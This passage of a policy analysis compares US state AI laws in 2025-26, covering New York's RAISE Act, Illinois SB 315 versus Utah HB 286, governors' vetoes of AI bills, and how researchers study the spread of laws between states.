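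The governor's better argument was consistency. Government Technology quotes her calling the law a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the final act copies SB 53 in many places, and that developers did not yet face the substantial extra burden that advocates of federal preemption had feared. The two laws still create some extra work because their reporting deadlines differ, and a company will probably prepare both reports to meet New York's shorter deadline.

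The sponsors publicly sided with neither camp. Gounardes called the final act the strongest law in the country, which was defensible in December 2025, when California's SB 53 was the only close rival. Bores said the act proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". Both had an interest in presenting the deal as a victory, but they were right that the final act is stricter than the draft Hochul first sent them.

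It is unclear whether the provisions cut from the RAISE Act will return. Hoylman-Sigal told Bragg and Mellins that sponsors can always return for what they lost, but the reporters found that a partial law makes it hard to revive enthusiasm for the rest. A bill on third-party verification of developers' compliance reached the Senate in May 2026 and was referred to a committee the same day, the last action recorded in FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026). The new office could also require more reporting and publication by regulation, without another bill. Its head answers to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints.

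## Why did a frontier AI bill pass in Illinois and die in Utah in 2026?

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026, four months after Utah's milder HB 286 died without a floor vote. The immediate reason is that the Democratic majority in Illinois moved its bill quickly, while Republican leaders in Utah's House set theirs aside. It is harder to say why they acted differently, because the White House's attitude and AI companies' level of support also differed between the two bills.

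### The milder bill was the one that failed

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 in January. Like SB 315, it broadly followed California's SB 53. Fiefia weakened the bill before its first hearing by removing a mandatory third-party audit and a plan to create standards for safety protocols (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). He kept a child protection plan, which he acknowledged went further than other states' rules.

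| | Utah HB 286 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's party | Republican | Democratic |
| Independent audit | No requirement | Every year |
| Child protection plan | Required for large chatbots that minors are likely to use | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | Same |
| Main duties begin | 6 May 2026 (as introduced) | 1 January 2028 |
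| Votes | Committee 8–0, no floor vote | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 |

Strictness does not explain why the Illinois bill passed and the Utah bill died. Utah's bill was less strict overall, and was more demanding than Illinois's mainly in its child protection plan and earlier start date.

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, criticized both features at the committee hearing on 27 January. Its representative, Andrew Wood, said the bill mixed child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models and set faster timelines than other states had. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list one other opponent, the Abundance Institute. Several parents' and child safety groups spoke in favor, and no AI developer spoke. The committee voted 8–0 for the bill, with two members missing the vote.

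Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, helped Fiefia present Utah's HB 286 and later helped shape the Illinois bill. TechNet opposed both bills. Because Wisor and TechNet were active in both states, their involvement can't explain why the results differed.

### How the Utah House stopped the bill without a recorded vote

HB 286 reached the House floor on 5 February. Fiefia opened the debate with the story of a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, and Majority Leader Casey Snider then moved to circle the bill, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*.

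Under the Utah Legislature's *House Floor Procedures*, a motion to set a bill aside in this way needs only a majority of the members present. The speaker may take it by voice vote, after which any five members can demand a recorded vote. The legislature's record of HB 286 shows no tally for Snider's motion, so apparently nobody demanded a recorded vote. Passing a bill, by contrast, takes at least 38 of the 75 representatives, and the House must record how each voted.

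Snider could not have killed the bill on his own, because his motion needed a majority. As the House sponsor, Fiefia was the only person who could move to uncircle the bill, which also required a majority, but no such motion appears in the record. He may have expected to lose, and he had reason to stay on good terms with the leadership. His other AI bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act (HB 438), was moving through the House at the time, and the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, was one of its cosponsors.

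After that, the leaders only had to wait, because the House cannot consider its own members' bills after the 42nd day of the 45-day session unless 50 representatives agree to suspend the rule. On 3 March the bill went to the Rules Committee. On 6 March, the last day of the session, the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the opening words a bill needs to become law. The rules allow a member to introduce an identical bill in a later session.

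A circled bill can still come to a vote. The Senate circled HB 438 on 4 March and took it up again the next day, when it failed 12 to 15, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). Voters can therefore look up which fifteen senators opposed HB 438, but not who stopped HB 286.

### The White House memo

On 12 February, a week after the House circled the bill, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) declared the administration "categorically opposed" to it. The one-sentence memo calls HB 286 "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without giving reasons. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* reported that the office sent the memo to Cullimore, although the bill had not yet reached his chamber.

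Utah Public Radio reported that the memo came a few days before Snider's motion, but the legislature's dated record shows that the motion came first. The memo therefore cannot have caused the House to circle the bill, though private pressure may have. According to Axios' source, White House officials had urged Fiefia over the previous two weeks not to move the bill forward, which means they started at about the time it reached the floor. None of the reports connects those conversations to Snider.

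The same source said the officials proposed no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that Fiefia could do nothing to satisfy the official he dealt with. On the strictness scale used earlier, the White House's ideal was 0. Fiefia could not have won a law by bargaining, the way Scott Wiener did in California.

The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, mentioned national security concerns but did not explain them when a reporter asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's worry about states telling the federal government what to do on national security. The bill gives this worry little support, since it placed its duties on companies and the text published by the Utah Legislature excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. Michael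 Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that generally backs President Trump, also doubted the national security explanation. He told NPR, in remarks KUER quoted, that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had pushed to loosen controls on chip exports to China, which Toscano thought a far greater security risk.

In an interview for NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia blamed the memo for the bill's failure, although he said he had already been hearing concerns from the administration. Melissa McKay, an advocate for the bill, said the memo created enough confusion to doom it. Both had supported the bill, and Fiefia could blame Washington without offending colleagues whose votes he would need the next year.

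HB 438 provides better evidence. It had the same sponsor as HB 286 and went through the same chamber in the same weeks, and the House passed it 68–1, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. It regulated chatbots that simulate relationships, and a White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. In late February, Schultz said the House would "for sure" move forward with the chatbot bill but would only keep studying HB 286, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). The House was therefore willing to regulate AI and to pass a bill by Fiefia, but it stopped the one that the White House opposed.

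But the leaders may have had their own reasons for disliking HB 286. Utah News Dispatch reported that Republican leaders opposed legislating how companies develop AI, because that could drive developers abroad. In 2025, Utah House Republican leaders had joined a letter opposing a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. So they probably objected to this bill, or to a public fight over it, rather than to state AI laws in general.

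HB 286 might have failed in any case. HB 438 lost in the Senate despite near-unanimous House support and the backing of the Senate majority leader, and HB 286 would have needed the same senators' votes.

### How Illinois passed its bill in two weeks

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, had already sponsored a bill with the same title as the eventual law, but PRIA's *AI Safety Measures Act* shows it still in committee. On 13 May, Senate Democrats announced a package of eight AI bills (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The spring session then had two weeks left, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate AI*.

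Illinois senators put the frontier AI text into SB 315, a predatory lending bill dating from January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaced everything after the enacting clause. This presumably saved time, because SB 315 had already started through the three required readings. The Senate passed the new text on 21 May and the House on 27 May.

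The Illinois majority used its control of the schedule to hurry the bill through, which left opponents little chance to organize. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Andreessen Horowitz, Amazon, Apple and Google, wrote to legislators on the morning of the House vote, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Utah's majority let its bill sit on the calendar for a month, while the White House objected, until time ran out.

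### The split in the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 as it went through the legislature (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Several trade groups opposed it, including NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*). TechNet objected mainly to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any established national standards.

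Linero had a point. SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring. But the state did not set any for AI safety, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company without either being clearly wrong.

The audit clause survived this criticism partly because it requires less than its opponents implied. Wisor told Dougherty that the audit checks only whether a company complies with its own framework. A company could therefore pass its audit and still release a dangerous model. The companies have until 2028 to prepare. Two of the companies facing audits had also accepted them, which made it harder for trade groups to call the requirement unworkable.

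The developers had their own reasons to support the bill. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that the bill would set a baseline for every leading developer. A company that already spends heavily on safety benefits when its rivals have to do the same.

OpenAI emphasized uniform rules. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel", although the company thought the federal government was well placed to lead. On the day the House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements, according to Crowell & Moring. OpenAI already had to comply with California's law, so SB 315 mostly added the audit, a faster reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations.

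### The liability bill

OpenAI also backed Illinois SB 3444, which would have shielded it and other developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their models. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced the bill in February. Fortune (2026) describes critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The shield would have covered cases in which a model helped someone create or use a biological or nuclear weapon.

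The bill would have protected a developer that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. If a company had published its reports but negligently missed a flaw in its safeguards, and a terrorist had exploited that flaw, the victims' families could not have held the company liable.

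The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on 18 February, and PPC Land (2026) reported that it had a committee deadline of 24 April. Anthropic opposed the bill in April. Fernandez told Fortune that transparency legislation should not give companies a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Crowell & Moring's summary of SB 315 lists no similar protection from liability.

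OpenAI's support for SB 315 makes more sense when the bill is compared with SB 3444. Both bills would have made OpenAI's legal position more predictable, and both would have rewarded or required publishing safety reports that it was largely producing already. It seems unlikely that OpenAI secretly agreed to accept audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits, because the law it endorsed contains no such protection.

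The companies' support probably did more to widen SB 315's margin than to secure its passage. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 even though OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so a Democratic legislature can pass a frontier AI bill without the developers' help. But 16 Assembly members voted against that bill, while no one in the Illinois House voted against SB 315.

### Party control and the governors

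Party control fits the two outcomes, since Utah's Republican legislature dropped its bill and Illinois's Democratic legislature passed one. But Republican legislators were not generally hostile to such bills. In Illinois, five senators, all Republicans, voted against SB 315, and no House Republican did. In early March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to protest against pressure on colleagues in Utah and elsewhere, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*.

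Democrats also responded to federal pressure. In Virginia, the Democratic majority shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills in 2026, partly because legislators worried about losing federal broadband money, according to Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure*. The White House could probably influence Republican leaders more easily, through loyalty or fear of a public quarrel.

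A governor's support may not be enough to pass an AI bill. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that covered consumer issues rather than the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The state Senate passed it, but House Speaker Daniel Perez said he would not bring it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Republicans controlled both chambers and the governorship in Florida, as they did in Utah.

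Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said people in Perez's position occupy a "choke point" and get "cowed and intimidated", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). But Carson's group wants more regulation, and Perez may have agreed with the White House without being intimidated. Either way, the White House did not need to persuade the governor or the Florida Senate once the speaker was on its side. The Swiss doctors in Ellen Immergut's study had a similar advantage.

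Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, did not appear to be an obstacle. On 19 February, a week after the memo, he said that AI regulation should be left to the states, but the bill stayed circled. His examples concerned sexualized chatbots, and he seemed more relaxed about companies developing models to compete with China, so he might not have accepted every part of HB 286.

Governor JB Pritzker's public support for SB 315 cannot explain the Illinois House vote, because reports that he intended to sign the bill, including Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), appeared after the House had passed it. Legislators may have known his view earlier. His public statement did make a late negotiation like New York's less likely. Pritzker could have used his amendatory veto to demand different wording, but he signed the bill unchanged on 6 July. He said he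 wanted "innovation with security", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, and blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law.

White House pressure did not stop every Republican from pursuing AI legislation. Pennsylvania State Senator Tracy Pennycuick, who sponsored a bill on chatbots and self-harm, told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing. In Ohio, the sponsor of a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood told Axios that he would consult the White House only after he finished rewriting it. Indiana's governor signed a bill limiting automated decisions about health claims. But these bills covered particular uses of AI and did not require frontier developers to limit catastrophic risks, so they are poor evidence of how another Republican state would treat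 a bill like HB 286.

### How much two cases can establish

Utah's HB 286 had unanimous committee support in a state with a trifecta and still died, so those advantages do not guarantee a floor vote. Illinois's SB 315 passed with a mandatory audit, so an audit requirement does not necessarily keep a frontier AI bill from passing.

Two cases are too few to tell how much each cause mattered. Utah and Illinois differed in party control, pressure from Washington, support from developers and the majority's wishes, and each difference favored passage in Illinois and failure in Utah. The causes may also depend on one another. The White House probably had more influence in Utah because Republicans led the legislature, and it could act through those leaders because they controlled the calendar. If so, none of these was the single real cause, since removing any one of them might have saved the bill.

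The bills also came up at different times. Utah's House postponed HB 286 in early February, and Illinois legislators voted on SB 315 in late May. Between those dates, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, alluded to Mythos at the signing. Illinois legislators had evidence of danger that Utah's had lacked, and some might have been less enthusiastic about the bill in February.

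Another attempt in Utah may soon provide a better comparison. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he expects the debate to continue in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill. If the White House stays out of the debate and the same House leaders block the bill again, their own views were probably the main obstacle in 2026. If it passes instead, the White House's opposition probably mattered more, unless the bill has also changed.

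## Do governors treat other AI bills the same way?

Governors have been as wary of other broad AI bills as Newsom was of SB 1047, and most of the bills they resisted came from legislatures their own party controlled. They have been much more willing to sign narrow bills, especially those on chatbots. Only a few frontier AI bills have reached a governor, so these other bills help show whether the response to frontier bills was unusual.

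### Colorado's two-year retreat

Newsom's veto message implied that AI law should depend on how people use a system. Colorado had already passed a law of that kind, SB 205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Developers had to document the risk of discrimination. Deployers had to manage that risk, review their systems every year, tell people when AI was making such a decision and let them appeal.

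Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed his state's AI bill but attached a letter listing his doubts. He called the bill a "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). His administration had asked the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, to settle for a task force. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that industry groups had asked for a veto.

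Polis probably signed because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it. Less than four weeks later he, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised changes in an open letter (State of Colorado, 2024). They wrote that "home grown businesses" feared prohibitive costs, and they proposed a narrower definition of AI and lighter duties for small companies that only use software made by others. This resembled a New York chapter amendment, except that nobody had agreed on the replacement text.

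Once Polis had signed the bill, the strict law would take effect unless legislators acted, so technology companies now needed a new bill. They failed to get one in the regular session of 2025. Polis then put the law on the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. After five days of talks, consumer groups, unions and some businesses had a tentative deal, but it collapsed over how liable companies should be when their technology discriminates, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Rodriguez blamed "big tech". Legislators passed a bill that only moved the start date to 30 June 2026, and Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor, took her name off it in protest.

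Under veto-player theory, Rodriguez could have refused any change and let his law take effect. He gave way instead, and later told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The theory treats each player's preferred policy as fixed, but his seems to have changed.

The final rewrite came from a group that Polis convened in October 2025, with members from consumer organizations, hospitals, school districts, small businesses and large technology companies. They unanimously agreed on a draft, which was published on 17 March 2026, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review of Colorado's AI bills. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the old law on 9 April, with federal support, and on 27 April a magistrate judge froze enforcement. xAI and the state's attorney general had both asked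 for the order, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The judge did not rule that the law was unconstitutional. The lawsuit cannot have started the retreat, because the draft came out three weeks earlier, but it may have hurried legislators.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 189, on 1 May and passed it 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 votes on SB 205 were 28–7 and 41–22. Polis signed SB 189 on 14 May. Companies must still tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, correct wrong data and offer human review. They no longer have to assess their systems for discrimination or take steps to prevent it.

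### Connecticut, where the threat of a veto was enough

Rodriguez had written SB 205 with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator who was sponsoring an identical bill. Just before Colorado's final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced he would veto Maroney's version. Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, feared it would stifle innovation and make Connecticut an outlier, according to Newsday (2024). The Democratic majority in the Senate had passed the bill, but the House never voted on it.

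Maroney narrowed the bill in 2025 and won Republican votes for it in the Senate (CT Mirror, 2025). Lamont threatened another veto, and the House dropped the bill again. News 12 Connecticut's *Thousands of bills didn’t pass this year* quotes Lamont worrying about "every state going out, doing their own thing". The state's main business lobby shared that concern and opposed the bill, according to CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025).

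In 2026 Maroney's third attempt, SB 5, passed the Senate 32–4 and the House 131–17, and Lamont signed it. CT Mirror (2026) traces the change to a deal in which legislators added Lamont's own proposals on chatbots, young people's use of social media and a "sandbox" for testing AI products under lighter rules, so a veto would have killed those proposals too. Maroney's part of the bill had also become milder. Employers must tell applicants and staff when AI shapes decisions about them, but they do not have to audit the software or assess its risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026).

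Lamont's explanation changed along with the bill. At the signing, he said states could no longer wait for Washington (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). SB 5 adds to the patchwork of state laws just as the 2025 bill would have, so the patchwork was probably not his decisive objection. The burden on business and the chance to pass his own proposals fit his decisions better.

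### Virginia and New York

Virginia is the one case here that party conflict could easily explain. Democrats narrowly passed HB 2094, another bill on AI in important decisions, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. The bill had a reputation as friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk's briefing *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025). Youngkin still called it "burdensome", and in his veto message he put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million, according to The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and the conservative group ALEC Action (2025) had both written to him opposing the bill. On 2 April the House let the veto stand (Plural Policy, 2025).

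Democrats gained control of both the governorship and the legislature when Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, but Virginia did not enact the vetoed bill. It instead enacted HB 797, which requires a legislative commission to study whether independent organizations could assess AI systems, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article from a startup lobby. Youngkin's party may therefore explain his veto but not why Virginia still has no such law.

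New York's A3411 would have required far less of companies. Any generative AI system would have had to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. Assembly Member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several legislators, including both of them. Both chambers passed it almost unanimously, but Governor Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

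The notice would have cost little to add, and ChatGPT already shows one. Leaving it out could have been very expensive. The fine was $1,000 for each user who did not see the notice, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), so a service with a million users in the state could have faced a bill of $1 billion. (The first draft set the fine at $25,000.)

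Hochul objected that A3411 applied the same rule to every system "regardless of context", including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and that this might violate free-speech protections. Newsom made a similar complaint in 2024, that SB 1047 covered even a model's most basic functions. Hochul's free-speech objection is partly persuasive, since a warning about accuracy makes little sense on a tool for writing fiction. But a federal district court had upheld another New York law that makes sellers disclose when an algorithm sets a personalized price. That ruling only partly supports A3411, because it is under appeal and concerns disclosure of a plain fact about the price.

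The trade group CCIA (2026) argued that courts accept compulsory warnings only where the science is beyond dispute, as with cigarettes, but few people dispute that chatbots make mistakes. CCIA's letter also attacked the word "inappropriate", which legislators had already deleted from the bill (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S934A*, 2025). The American Fintech Council (2026), which represents financial technology companies, made a better case. It said the bill did not distinguish a general chatbot from a tool built for one regulated task, and that people stop reading warnings they see everywhere. It also called the notice "one-size-fits-all", a phrase Hochul used three months later, though the phrase is too common to prove that she took it from the letter.

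This veto counts against the prediction that governors who can propose wording will bargain instead of vetoing. Hochul could have offered a chapter amendment limiting the notice to general-purpose chatbots, much as she had rewritten the RAISE Act, but Campbell reported no such offer. Vanel hopes to reach a compromise with her in 2027, so the veto may be part of a longer negotiation.

### What the failures share

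The table covers these cases and one more, a Colorado bill against software that helps landlords coordinate rents. Polis vetoed it in 2025.

| Bill | Outcome | Governor | Legislature | Governor's stated reason | Who lobbied against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 205 | Signed 2024, delayed 2025, replaced 2026 | Democrat | Democratic | Complex compliance, harm to innovation, patchwork of state laws | Consumer Technology Association, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
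| Connecticut bills of 2024 and 2025 | Died in the House after veto threats | Democrat | Democratic | Harm to innovation, patchwork of state laws | State business lobby (2025) |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Vetoed 2025 | Republican | Democratic | Burden on startups and small firms | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, ALEC Action |
| Colorado HB 25-1004 (rents) | Vetoed 2025 | Democrat | Democratic | Too broad, legal uncertainty for legitimate businesses | Real estate and software industries |
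| New York A3411 | Vetoed 2026 | Democrat | Democratic | Too broad, possible conflict with free speech | Technology, finance and business trade groups |

Every bill in the table faced organized opposition, but that doesn't fully explain the outcomes. The same kinds of groups opposed Illinois's SB 315, which became law, and asked Polis to veto SB 205, which he signed. New York is the only state in the table where the governor gave constitutional doubt as a reason.

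Cost to local firms is a more useful explanation, and it distinguishes most of these bills from the frontier ones. A law on hiring or lending software affects banks, hospitals and other employers in every district, and they know their legislators. Frontier AI laws put their main duties on a few companies with revenue above $500 million, most of them in California. This may be why the only outright veto of a frontier AI bill was in California. Governors of other states can regulate the large developers at little cost to local employers.

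Breadth matters too, but a broad law can pass. SB 189 covers nearly the same list of decisions as SB 205 but won by much larger margins because it asks companies to do much less. New York's A3411 also asked for very little and still failed. One difference is that Polis's own group had drafted SB 189, while Vanel told Campbell that he had worked on A3411's wording with the industry. Lamont signed a bill that contained his own proposals, and Newsom signed SB 53 after his own advisers had reported. Governors prefer to help with bills they already like, so their involvement may reflect their support more than cause it. Even so, a sponsor who has agreed on the text with companies may still lack the governor's agreement.

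### Chatbot laws

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, spread quickly over the same period. California and New York enacted them in 2025, and fourteen more states followed in the first half of 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in six of the fourteen, and Republicans did in eight. Most of these laws require companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human and to make it respond safely when someone mentions suicide or self-harm. The parties differ mainly on age checks and parental supervision, where Republican bills tend to be stricter.

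These chatbot laws address harms to identifiable victims, many of them children, and regulate one kind of product. CAID found that Colorado's successful AI bills also tended to address specific harms and attract sponsors from both parties. Republican leaders had another reason to support the chatbot laws, because President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety. Some of the laws are fairly strict, such as Oregon's, which lets individuals sue. But governors may still veto chatbot bills that go further than they want, as Newsom did in October 2025 with the stricter LEAD for Kids Act.

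### Same-party vetoes

Governors have vetoed bills from legislatures that their own party controlled, so a party does not always act as a single veto player. Polis vetoed the rent bill and, in 2026, a bill on setting prices and wages with surveillance data, which Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, lists among that year's Colorado bills. Hochul vetoed A3411, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the LEAD for Kids Act. Maine's Democratic governor vetoed a moratorium on data centers that Democratic majorities had passed.

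These cases do not show that party is irrelevant. Most states have trifectas, and Democratic legislators introduced more than three-quarters of the AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, so Democratic governors were likely to receive most of their AI bills from their own party. Measuring the effect of divided government would require knowing how many AI bills reached governors in states with and without trifectas. Roughly one state in five has divided government, but all fourteen states that passed chatbot laws in 2026 had trifectas, which hints that divided government does matter. It may stop AI bills before they reach the governor, in which case they would not appear in any list of vetoes.

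### The failures nobody vetoed

Vetoes are a small but unusually visible share of failures. Of the roughly 24 bills on high-risk or automated decisions that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, 19 never got past introduction. Youngkin vetoed one of the others. Chatbot bills were the most successful kind in 2026, but even there legislators had introduced more than 100 to get those fourteen laws.

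Bills that die early also fail for different reasons than vetoed bills. Three Colorado proposals to use AI against wildfires failed because they cost money, according to CAID, and no governor had to object. Vetoed bills are those that a legislature wanted and a governor did not, so they are better evidence of what governors dislike than of why AI bills fail. A count of vetoes also understates governors' influence. It would include nothing for Connecticut in 2024 or 2025, although Lamont stopped the state's main AI bill in both years.

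## How do researchers detect the spread of laws, and what have they found for AI?

Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. The idea seems to have spread from state to state, but the pattern would look much the same if each legislature had responded independently to the same news stories about chatbots and teenagers. Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. To detect it, researchers have to show that states influenced one another, not just that their laws are alike. Gilardi (2016) therefore distinguishes diffusion from convergence, the degree to which different states' policies become more alike.

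Political scientists have studied how laws spread between states since the 1960s, and a few have now applied their methods to state AI bills. They have found little sign that AI laws spread between neighboring states, or that states copy much of each other's wording. But their data are mostly too limited to rule out a moderate effect, and hardly any of the bills concern frontier AI.

### Leaders and followers

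Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, collected adoption dates for 88 programs, from highway departments to civil rights laws, each enacted by at least twenty states before 1965. For each program, he scored states by how long they waited to adopt it, from 0 for the first state to 1 for the last, so a state that adopted ten years into a twenty-year spread got 0.5. He then subtracted each state's average from 1 to get its innovation score. New York came first with 0.656, California third with 0.604 and Mississippi last with 0.298. Larger, wealthier and more industrial states generally scored higher.

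Walker argued that officials decide by analogy, looking for another state that has already dealt with the same problem. A working example elsewhere calms fears about a new program and can embarrass a government that holds back. In the 1940s, Governor Walter Edge of New Jersey wanted more time to study a law against discrimination, but he wrote that delay was politically impossible once New York had passed one.

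Walker pictured the states as a tree, with a few pioneers at the top that watch one another and followers that mostly copy the pioneer in their own region. He thought Illinois officials were unlikely to see New York or California as legitimate guides, but Illinois later enacted a frontier AI law after both of those states had.

His most vivid evidence of copying is that ten states reproduced two serious typographical errors from California's 1931 fair trade law, which let manufacturers control retail prices. After somebody noticed the errors, seventeen states copied Arkansas's law instead. But Arkansas had taken its wording from a model by the National Association of Retail Druggists, so those states may have been responding to the druggists' lobby rather than to Arkansas.

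### Event history analysis

Neighboring states often adopt a law at about the same time because they have similar economies and voters. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, introduced event history analysis to policy research to account for both these similarities and the influence of neighboring states. The method estimates each state's chance of adopting a policy in each year, given that it has not yet done so.

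Each state that could still adopt the policy, known collectively as the risk set, contributes one row of data per year, marked 1 if it adopted the policy that year and 0 if it did not. A state that adopts in the third year contributes three rows, marked 0, 0 and 1, and then drops out, while a state that never adopts contributes a 0 every year. A regression then relates these outcomes to both the state's own characteristics and its neighbors' earlier adoptions. If an apparent neighbor effect really comes from similar conditions in neighboring states, it should shrink toward zero in this regression, but only if the researcher has measured the conditions that matter.

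Berry and Berry tested the method on state lotteries, which began with New Hampshire's in 1964. They expected neighboring states to influence each other because a neighbor's experience reduces uncertainty about what a policy will do and helps politicians justify an unpopular one. They also expected voters who see a popular policy across the border to ask for it at home. Berry and Berry found considerable support for a theory that combines these influences with a state's own motives, resources and obstacles.

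### Four reasons to follow another government

Adoptions can cluster for different reasons. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) separated four mechanisms by studying antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

Learning means adopting a policy because it has worked elsewhere. Shipan and Volden could not measure success city by city, so they looked at how widely other cities in the same state had adopted the policy. They justified this by noting that antismoking laws eventually proved effective and cities rarely repealed them. Researchers could not yet do the same for frontier AI laws, because Newsom signed the first one only in September 2025 and nobody knows how well it works.

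Economic competition can discourage a government from adopting a rule that its neighbors lack, because it may fear losing business to them. It can also encourage adoption, because uniform rules help everybody. Connecticut's governor followed the first line of reasoning when he worried that his state would become an outlier on AI. OpenAI followed the second when it backed the Illinois bill as a step toward a common national direction.

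Imitation means copying a government to resemble it. Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did. They tested for imitation by checking whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbor.

Coercion occurs when a government uses its power to penalize another government or forbid a policy outright. The federal government got states to raise the drinking age by threatening to withhold highway money, and the tobacco industry lobbied for state laws that blocked stricter city ones. White House pressure on states over AI is also a form of coercion, which can stop laws from spreading as well as spread them.

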